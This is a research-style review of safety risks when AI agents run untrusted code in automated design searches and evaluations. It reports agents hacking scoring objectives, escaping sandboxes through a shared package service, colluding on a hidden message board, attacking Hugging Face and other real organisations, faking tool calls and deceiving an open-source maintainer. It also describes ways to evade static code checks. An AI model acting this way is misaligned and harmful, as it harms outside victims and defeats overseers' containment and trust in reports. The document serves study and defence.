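Several recent projects have produced corrupted scores. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a signal-processing candidate returned only two samples and still scored 0.9259, because the evaluator never checked output length. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests and a reference solution from a repository's version history during preliminary runs of Hyperagents.

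Objective hacking can become less frequent as a search goes on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested agents from one lineage on 38 cases of writing fast code for graphics processors, a kind of task that the search had not used for selection. The first agent hacked the objective in 55% of cases, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. A human-designed agent did so in 39%. The search kept the scores that agents saw while working separate from those used to select them. This may have helped, but the measurements don't identify which changes caused the decline.

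### Damage that later candidates inherit

A program can pass every test, enter the archive and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using simulated services in which a program must check permissions before acting. Language models rewrote the programs to reduce their running costs. One way to do this was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it until the local record changed, which was safe under the original rules.

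The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could end elsewhere without the local record changing. They ran 48 searches with components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve. In 22 of them, the search kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive contained a correct one. After the researchers rescored the archive with current tests, the search always chose a program that passed them all. Three of these programs still acted without permission in separate tests.

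This controlled experiment deliberately changed a rule, so 22 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary searches. The experiment does show that a search can keep a harmful program even when the means to replace it already exist.

According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an attacker who poisons even a few training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks on later, clean tasks.

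### Is there evidence of models with their own aims?

These cases can all be explained without assuming that the model has aims of its own. Extending a time limit helps an experiment finish, and searching for the evaluator's source code could help an agent raise its score. Zelikman and colleagues describe a model's "intent" as ill-defined.

Damage that recurs across different tasks without improving the score would be stronger evidence, especially if the agent concealed it. Researchers who looked only at scores and code changes could easily miss such damage, since a command the agent runs during a trial may affect neither.

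### What a finding of no harm can establish

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it generated. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and monitored performance and code changes. A search on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the agents had a shell throughout. The developers would probably have noticed if the agents had often tried to wipe disks or attack other machines, so their report is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious harm in that setting.

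It is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because one search generates only 80 agents. If each agent independently had a 0.42% chance of containing code that bypasses the sandbox, the rate measured for GPT-4 in STOP, about 71% of searches would contain no example.

A negative finding also depends on how carefully someone looked. Peng and colleagues searched recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs such as file access, then manually reviewed every flagged item. For their own system's equation-discovery runs, they searched more than 4,000 evaluations and 1,857 analysis scripts. They found no successful access to hidden data in the final runs, but they did find failed attempts, most of which would not have shown up in the scores. A sandbox can also hide attempts, because a blocked connection may look like an ordinary network error.

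Some projects leave failed runs out of their results. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), a run that bypasses the evaluator is "discarded rather than reported". This keeps cheating out of the performance figures, but readers can't use the published results to estimate how often it occurred.

Testing for safety during the search doesn't fully solve the problem. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolved scaffold that scored perfectly on safety in the cases used in the search, but none of that security carried over to other cases.

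An agent may also lose safeguards without causing any harm at first. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studied agents with four written safeguards against the same harm. If an edit removes one, the others can still prevent the harm, so checking only for harmful outcomes would miss the edit. Harm appeared when the researchers switched to weaker models. The study covered only two environments, and the researchers made most of the deletions themselves. Still, the absence of harm with one model is limited evidence that the same scaffold will be safe with another.

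Detailed logs make a negative finding easier to check. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and failures, and released the logs for others to audit. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models improve scaffolds, also records rule violations.

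## What the 2026 incidents show about evaluation runs

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The evaluations set frontier models hacking tasks, and in OpenAI's case some of the trouble began in training runs. Although these were not design searches, the incidents are relevant because design search also has many agents executing code to raise a score. All three organisations published dates, counts and likely causes, so the incidents are much better documented than most failures in research systems.

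### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of OpenAI's incident, gives an agent a program with a specified vulnerability. The agent must produce a working attack and prove its success by retrieving a piece of secret data, the flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the agents installed software through a shared internal package service.

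Agents had been misusing that service since the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get access through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

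On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The run continued until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

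Agents regained internet access about a day after the restart, this time through a previously unknown vulnerability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, reconstructed much of what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

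The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and combined them with weaknesses in the platform. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

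Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a break-in to its own infrastructure. OpenAI did not connect the two incidents until 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

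In one of the runs on 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that agents from an earlier run had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main target was information about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how that check worked. But OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

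The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% still took part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, which may be right about the motive.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to collect information for other agents. This behavior doesn't fit an agent that pursues only its own score, but it is weak evidence for aims unrelated to the evaluation, because the experiments served other agents' scores. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about faking their transcripts always meant to fool the automated scorer, never a person.

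The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI defined its scope and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had no access to the main model involved. They spent six days on site, and AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, did most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

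OpenAI points to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents as causes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

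Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface offered no way to do that. It searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model.

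OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, removed the package service from the research environment and shut down the prototype's model family by the end of the month. It now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, with a second, independent layer of network controls around them. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check such claims.

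### Anthropic: six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

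All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the evaluation environment, had misunderstood each other. No agent had to break out of containment, and the attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

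In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It realised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

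In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after determining that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, and said it would monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the early part of each run, when the models had been told something false, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real.

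### AISI: open internet access by choice

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

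In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found that no one was harmed, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

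The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began, because general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. None of the agents tried to escape the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the incident.

AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look unsolvable without going out of bounds. The agents also had no instruction against deceiving people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. AISI has since decided to stop granting internet access by default and to make staff justify it for each evaluation. It is also building monitoring that can block actions during a run. On 1 October, it published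 an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

### How far this applies to design search

The most transferable lesson is that separate sandboxes do not keep candidates apart if all of them can write to the same shared service. Coding agents need to install packages, so a search that runs many candidates at once may well give them a common package server or cache. Every service a candidate can reach is effectively part of the containment boundary. A design search also already has a way to pass messages in its archive and run logs, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise one.

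Pressure to score carries over too, and a design search adds selection to it. Suppose a benchmark resembles ExploitGym and its 198 unsolved tasks really are impossible. An honest candidate can then solve at most 78% of the tasks. A candidate whose scaffold keeps the model trying until it finds an illegitimate route can score higher, and the search will favour it. The closest parallel is OpenAI's training runs, which rewarded agents for getting past limits, and the behaviour became more common. Training changes the model's weights and a design search changes the scaffold, but both select for higher scores. STOP selected programs that ignored their call limits, which shows that this can happen with scaffolds as well.

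Agents in ExploitGym, Anthropic's exercises and AISI's challenge were all told to attack something, so hacking was the expected way to succeed, whereas a search that scores agents on mathematics or bug fixes gives no such instruction. Even so, OpenAI's agents first tried to get round network limits during ordinary tasks, filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, when something they needed was missing. Only the hacking evaluation led to an attack on the scale of July's, so someone running a search on ordinary coding tasks has more reason to expect small violations than an attack of that size.

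Safeguards also differ. All three organisations had switched off filters that customers cannot normally remove. A design search that calls a commercial model keeps whatever filters the provider runs on its servers, but one that runs a downloaded model locally has no filters unless the operator adds them.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the scaffold and system prompt of its commercial products. But a design search rewrites both the scaffold and the prompts. It can drop a candidate's safety instructions because a shorter prompt scored better, unless the operator keeps those instructions where the search cannot edit them.

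Only AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, and many searches can do without it. The other two organisations meant their agents to have no internet access. An operator who relies on having no internet access therefore has to test whether the network is really closed, since the agents at Anthropic were told in the prompt that it was, but nobody had checked.

Most published design searches used weaker models. Meta Agent Search, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which could hardly have found unknown vulnerabilities in commercial software. This difference disappears when a current frontier model drives the search. The difference in tasks also matters less, because a model that can break into a production system during a hacking test has the same skills while it repairs a bug. The differences in filters and network access remain because they depend on the operator's choices,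 but a mistake in either can do more damage with a stronger model.

It is less clear whether newer models are also more inclined to cross a boundary, so an operator can't assume that the next model will behave better. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped on recognising a real target, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases. By contrast, AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often than its predecessors did.

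In some respects, the incidents may understate the risk of a design search. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing models, and their agents did all this without a search rewriting the scaffold to raise the score. General security monitoring caught the agents at OpenAI and AISI, but a group running a design search may have no security team. If it records only scores and code changes, it would probably learn of similar attacks from the victims, if at all.

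The frequencies of these incidents can't be applied to other settings. At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, about one in five. Anthropic's review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. The runs differed in models, tasks and network access. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left.

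## Counting the runs and estimating the chance of a harmful one

An operator can work out the number of runs from the settings of a new search, but can't look up how often its candidates will do harm. The number of runs determines how rare harm per run must be for the whole search to be acceptably safe.

### Exposure before the search starts

In the ARC experiment, Meta Agent Search produced 25 new agents, and Hu and colleagues tested each one five times on 20 validation and 60 test questions. That makes 25 × 80 × 5 = 10,000 runs. Only the 2,500 validation runs guided the search. The other 7,500 measured accuracy on unseen questions but executed the same untrusted code.

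The search evaluates a candidate again after each repair, so five repairs could add as many as 500 runs for one design and 12,500 for all 25. The real number was probably much lower, since a broken function tends to fail early. The five hand-designed agents, which also run code that the model writes, add another 2,000 runs if they went through the same tests.

A single trial run can also execute many programs. The best ARC agent gets five programs from the model and runs each on the example grids. If a program solves at least one example, the agent refines it three times and runs each new version. Finally, it writes and runs one more program. Each trial run therefore executes between 6 and 21 programs that the model has just written, or between 2,400 and 8,400 over this agent's 400 trial runs.

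The number of runs in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on how many candidates pass each stage. On SWE-bench, 80 candidates with 10 tasks each make 800 runs. If every candidate ran 60 tasks, the total would be 4,800. At the reported pass rate of 51.3%, about 41 candidates probably reached the second stage, for a total of about 2,850 runs. Each candidate that qualifies for the longest test adds 140 runs. Producing the candidates takes another 80 self-editing runs, and scoring executes the edited code once more after each task.

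The cost of the search provides a rough check on the number of runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or almost $6 per task, and that the whole search cost about $22,000. That would pay for roughly 3,800 runs if there were no other costs, so the estimate of 4,800 is probably too high. The ARC search probably made more runs but cost only about $500, or five cents per run, so a search's budget is a poor guide to its exposure.

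### From one run to a whole search

Let p be the chance that a single run is harmful, by a definition of harm that the operator has chosen beforehand, and let n be the number of runs. If p is the same for every run and the runs are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Runs | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
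|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 55% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2,850 | 94% | 25% | 3% |
| 4,800 | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

When n × p is small, the result is close to n × p. It is never higher than that, even if the runs are not independent. An operator who wants less than a 1% chance of harm in 10,000 runs therefore needs p below one in a million.

In practice, p varies from run to run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that allows for unequal chances, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The paper studies single queries to language models, where much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour. In a design search, the equivalent might be an impossible task given to an unusually persistent candidate. A pilot on a handful of ordinary tasks could miss such combinations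 and give far too low an estimate of p.

### What a clean record establishes

If a search finishes 10,000 runs without harm, the probability p that a run causes harm may still be above zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. Under this rule, p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence after n clean runs. Setting the probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly this limit. For 10,000 clean runs, it is 3 in 10,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the limit rises to about 4.6 in 10,000.

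This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' use of the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are.

Even so, a clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If p were 3 in 10,000, a second search of the same size would have a 95% chance of at least one harmful run. Someone who considered every value of p equally likely before the first search would, after seeing its clean record, put the chance of a harmful run in the second at about 50%. A lower estimate requires some other reason to think p is small, such as the candidates' lack of a shell.

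Lowering the bound on p to one in a million would take three million clean runs, which would cost about $150,000 at the ARC price and $17.5 million at the SWE-bench price. The bound also assumes that monitoring catches every harmful run. If it catches only half of them, the bound for 10,000 clean runs doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour before it appears. For each test query, they estimate the probability of an unwanted answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless, and extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the method requires the later queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries, and a design search breaks that condition whenever it produces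 a new kind of candidate.

Another approach is to build a sampler that produces examples of the rare behaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares such methods and finds that no earlier training method beats the simple baseline of sampling the original model, keeping the answers that show the behaviour and fine-tuning the model on them. This baseline needs real examples to start with, so finding the rarest behaviour still takes a lot of sampling.

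### Many runs of one candidate

A candidate's runs are not independent, because they share a scaffold. Suppose that 1% of designs contain a fault, that the fault causes harm in 1% of their runs, and that all other designs are harmless. The average p is 1 in 10,000, as in the table above. With 25 designs and 400 runs each, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 22%, compared with 63% for independent runs. The expected number of harmful runs is one in both cases, but with the shared fault, most searches have none and a search that includes a faulty design has about four.

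Correlation makes a completely clean search more likely but less informative. The 10,000 runs tested only 25 designs. If a faulty design would almost certainly show its fault within 400 runs, the clean record puts an upper limit of about 11% on the share of faulty designs. This is often the more useful figure because the next search will produce new designs.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, descendants inherit code from their ancestors, so the designs are not independent. And when all the candidates call the same model, a weakness in that model can affect every run.

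### How selection changes the rate

The formula treats p as fixed, but a search keeps changing the candidates. If a harmful trait also raises the score, later generations will contain more of it. Let x be the share of candidates with the trait, and suppose that they leave w times as many descendants as the others. The share in the next generation is

x′ = wx / (wx + 1 − x).

The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule gives an idea of how large w might be. A parent with score α gets a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))), divided by one plus its number of working children. If two agents have equally many working children, one that solves 50% of the tasks is 1.86 times as likely to be selected as one that solves 40%. A trait that adds ten percentage points could therefore nearly double an agent's number of descendants.

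In this example, w = 2 and each generation has 100 candidates, each run ten times. The trait starts in one candidate and causes harm in 1% of the runs of any candidate that has it.

| Generation | Share with the trait | Average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 7% | 1 in 1,340 |
| 7 | 39% | 1 in 255 |
| 10 | 84% | 1 in 119 |

The expected number of harmful runs among the 10,000 is about 30, compared with one if the share were a constant 1%. The early runs give little warning, since there is about an even chance that the first three generations pass without harm.

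The example assumes that each generation replaces the last. In an archive that keeps old agents as possible parents, the trait spreads much more slowly. With the same w, one carrier in an archive of 100 agents becomes only about four by the time the archive holds 200. A trait that appears when the archive holds just a few agents is more worrying because it starts with a much larger share of the archive.

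The advantage can also be larger than two. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. A harmful trait can be favoured even if the harm itself doesn't raise the score. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), safety measures often reduce performance somewhat, so selection can favour candidates that have dropped them.

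Evidence is mixed on whether objective hacking increases as a search continues. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on the tests that guided the search with their results on held-out tests. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by contrast, reported falling rates. Selection raises p when the harmful behaviour improves a candidate's score, so an operator should check whether it does before assuming a rising or constant rate.

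### A new model needs a new estimate

Rates can also differ greatly between closely related models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9%. An operator who measured the first model and then switched to the second would expect 60 exploits in 10,000 similar runs but get about 1,390. The survey declines to infer from such comparisons that larger models generally cheat more, so the operator can't use a new model's size to adjust the old rate.

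The rate can change even when the model stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became less safe after gathering experience only from benign tasks, with the model's weights unchanged.

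A search on bug fixes doesn't involve requests for harmful code, so these percentages don't estimate its p. But they are a good reason to restart the count of clean runs after changing the model or making a large change to the scaffold or its memory.

### Average loss and limits on probability

The estimates so far group all harmful runs together, but a crashed machine and a leaked medical database need different treatment. For crashes, the operator only needs to know the average loss. If one run in 1,000 crashes a machine and each crash costs $20 in lost work, 10,000 runs lose about $200. That is less than the ARC search spent on model calls, and the operator can include it in the budget.

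The same arithmetic is misleading for harm that nobody can undo. A one-in-50,000 chance of $10 million in damage to another organisation also averages $200, but a small research group could not pay for the damage, and the victims never agreed to the risk. Money cannot repair some harms, such as leaked medical records. Jones and colleagues likewise focus on whether a high-stakes failure occurs at all, because even one can be catastrophic.

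For irreversible harm, the operator should therefore limit the probability that it happens even once. The limit has to cover all planned searches, because a small chance per search adds up. Suppose a group plans 20 searches of 10,000 runs each and accepts a total chance of 0.1%. Then p, the chance per run, can be at most about 5 in a billion. A limit like this doesn't account for how bad the harm is, so leaking one person's records counts the same as leaking a million people's. Separate limits for different sizes of harm partly solve this, but someone still has to choose the limits.

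No clean record could demonstrate such a low p, since the rule of three would require 600 million runs, so the operator has to rely on containment. The chance of harm is the chance that a run attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one run in 10,000 makes an attempt, containment can fail at most once in 20,000 attempts to keep p that low. The operator can test containment directly with programs that deliberately try forbidden actions. But attempts are not independent either. If one candidate finds a gap in the sandbox and nobody closes it, others may be able to use it too, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

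## Deciding which candidates not to run

Harmful attempts also become rarer if the search never runs the candidates most likely to make them. The general problem is known as safe exploration. A system has to try options to find out which are good, but some do damage when tried. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call the version for searches "selective discovery", which means finding the desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. Their example is a robot controller that breaks the robot before the evaluation returns a bad score.

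### SafeOpt: testing only what is probably safe

For some searches, this problem has a mathematical solution. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) wanted to find the best electrode settings for stimulating an injured spinal cord, where bad settings can be painful. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), such as the muscle response it produces, and counts as safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting while testing only safe ones.

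It needs two things at the start. The first is a seed set of settings already known to be safe. The second is a limit L on how fast f can change, so that for any two settings

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between them. This is called Lipschitz continuity, and it means that similar settings have similar effects.

In each round, SafeOpt fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model gives every setting a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) that very probably enclose the true value. SafeOpt then adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

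ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the threshold is 5, a tested setting has a lower bound of 8, and f changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within 1.5 units is then safe, because f can drop by at most 3 over that distance, which leaves it at 5 or above. Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. It tests whichever of these is most uncertain, then repeats the process.

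If the assumptions hold, every test is safe with a probability the user chooses in advance, and SafeOpt eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may never find the best setting overall, which could lie beyond a stretch of unsafe settings. On data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while an ordinary optimiser soon did.

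The guarantee is easily lost, even in its own field. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the implementations they know of replace the proven confidence bounds with rules of thumb, because the proven bounds are often too cautious to allow any exploration. With such a rule, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one synthetic function tested at least one unsafe point. The limit L is also hard to obtain, because estimating it from data requires tests that must themselves be safe.

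### Why agent code breaks the smoothness assumption

SafeOpt works on electrode settings because a small change in the setting makes a small change in the effect. Code doesn't have this property. For example, the shell command "rm -rf ~/build" deletes one folder of build files, but with a space after the tilde, it deletes the user's home directory.

Suppose a harmless program has a safety value of 1, a harmful one has 0, the threshold is 0.5, and distance is the number of characters changed. Changing one character can take the value from 1 to 0, so L must be at least 1. Even if a program is known with certainty to be harmless, the guaranteed value for a program one character away is then only 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. This is below the threshold, so the safe set never grows beyond the seed. A better measure of distance, such as one based on what the programs do, might help, but an operator would need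 to know in advance how quickly safety can change with that distance.

An agent's behaviour can also vary when its code stays the same. *DarwinX* (2026), which evolves agent scaffolds, notes that repeated runs of one agent on the same tasks diverge even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. SafeOpt tolerates noisy measurements, but its guarantee concerns the average value f(x), so an agent with an excellent average can still delete a directory in one run out of a thousand.

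Without a guarantee, the operator has to exclude candidates using rules and judgement, which can also exclude good designs. Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards a fixed target. They compare two imaginary societies developing a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share, which prevents some of those discoveries but probably slows progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations about how much control a search should have.

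### Two limits on reading code

Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that deletes nothing will finish, because adding a file-deleting line to the end of P makes a program that deletes a file exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for all programs, whether they finish.

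The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but not one that may also answer "don't know". If the search rejects every program that gets this answer, it can still avoid all the harmful ones, though it will lose some harmless ones too. The question is trivial if the language is narrow enough. For example, no AutoML-Zero program can delete a file. A time limit also makes the question decidable in principle, since one could run the program until time is up, but the check is meant to happen before the program runs.

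The other limit applies only to agents, because the model generates their commands during the run. Even a perfect analysis of the code would show that any agent with an unrestricted shell might delete files, so a screen based on this result has to reject all such agents or none. Code screening is therefore much more useful for candidates like those in FunSearch, whose code specifies everything they will do, than for coding agents.

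### What an imperfect screen does to a search

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are harmful. A screen catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Accepted | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Screening reduces the share of harmful candidates among those that run from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. That is a useful reduction, but one harmful candidate still gets its full set of trial runs. Five out of six rejected candidates were harmless. Because harmful candidates are rare, this would be true of many quite accurate screens.

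Whether losing 50 harmless designs matters depends on which ones they are. If the errors are random, the search loses 5% of its output and can make up for it by running slightly longer. But screens tend to reject designs that look unusual, so the 50 may include the unusual, working designs that the search is meant to find.

If the two screens make independent mistakes, adding a second with the same error rates would cut the expected number of harmful candidates that pass from 1 to 0.1 and raise the number of harmless ones wrongly rejected to about 97. Two reviews by the same model probably make correlated mistakes, so combining different kinds of screen should work better than repeating one.

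### Restricted languages and static checks

The screen that takes the least compute is a design language in which harmful candidates are hard to write. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes each design as a set of agents, a set of tools, and a graph showing which agents may communicate. Earlier searches represented designs as free-form Python, which often mixed the definitions of agents and tools. Because *MaMa* separates them, a program can list every tool in a design and reject any that the operator hasn't approved, using almost no compute per candidate.

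A restricted language blocks operations outside its vocabulary, but agents can still misuse the ones it allows. In the code-generation environment that Nöther and colleagues used, an agent with malicious instructions wrote and ran a program that deleted all the user's files. A restricted language can also exclude many designs, and this loss is invisible because the search never produces them. Hu and colleagues chose Python to avoid it. It is unclear how much a search loses in practice. The comparison search in *MaMa* used the same structured language, so it doesn't measure the difference.

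Static checks examine code without running it. *OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose default check blocks code with clear signs of an attack and lets everything else run, including code it doesn't recognise. A check like this takes milliseconds and catches careless mistakes and crude attacks. It misses a program that assembles the name of a forbidden function from two pieces of text, or one that fetches its harmful code later.

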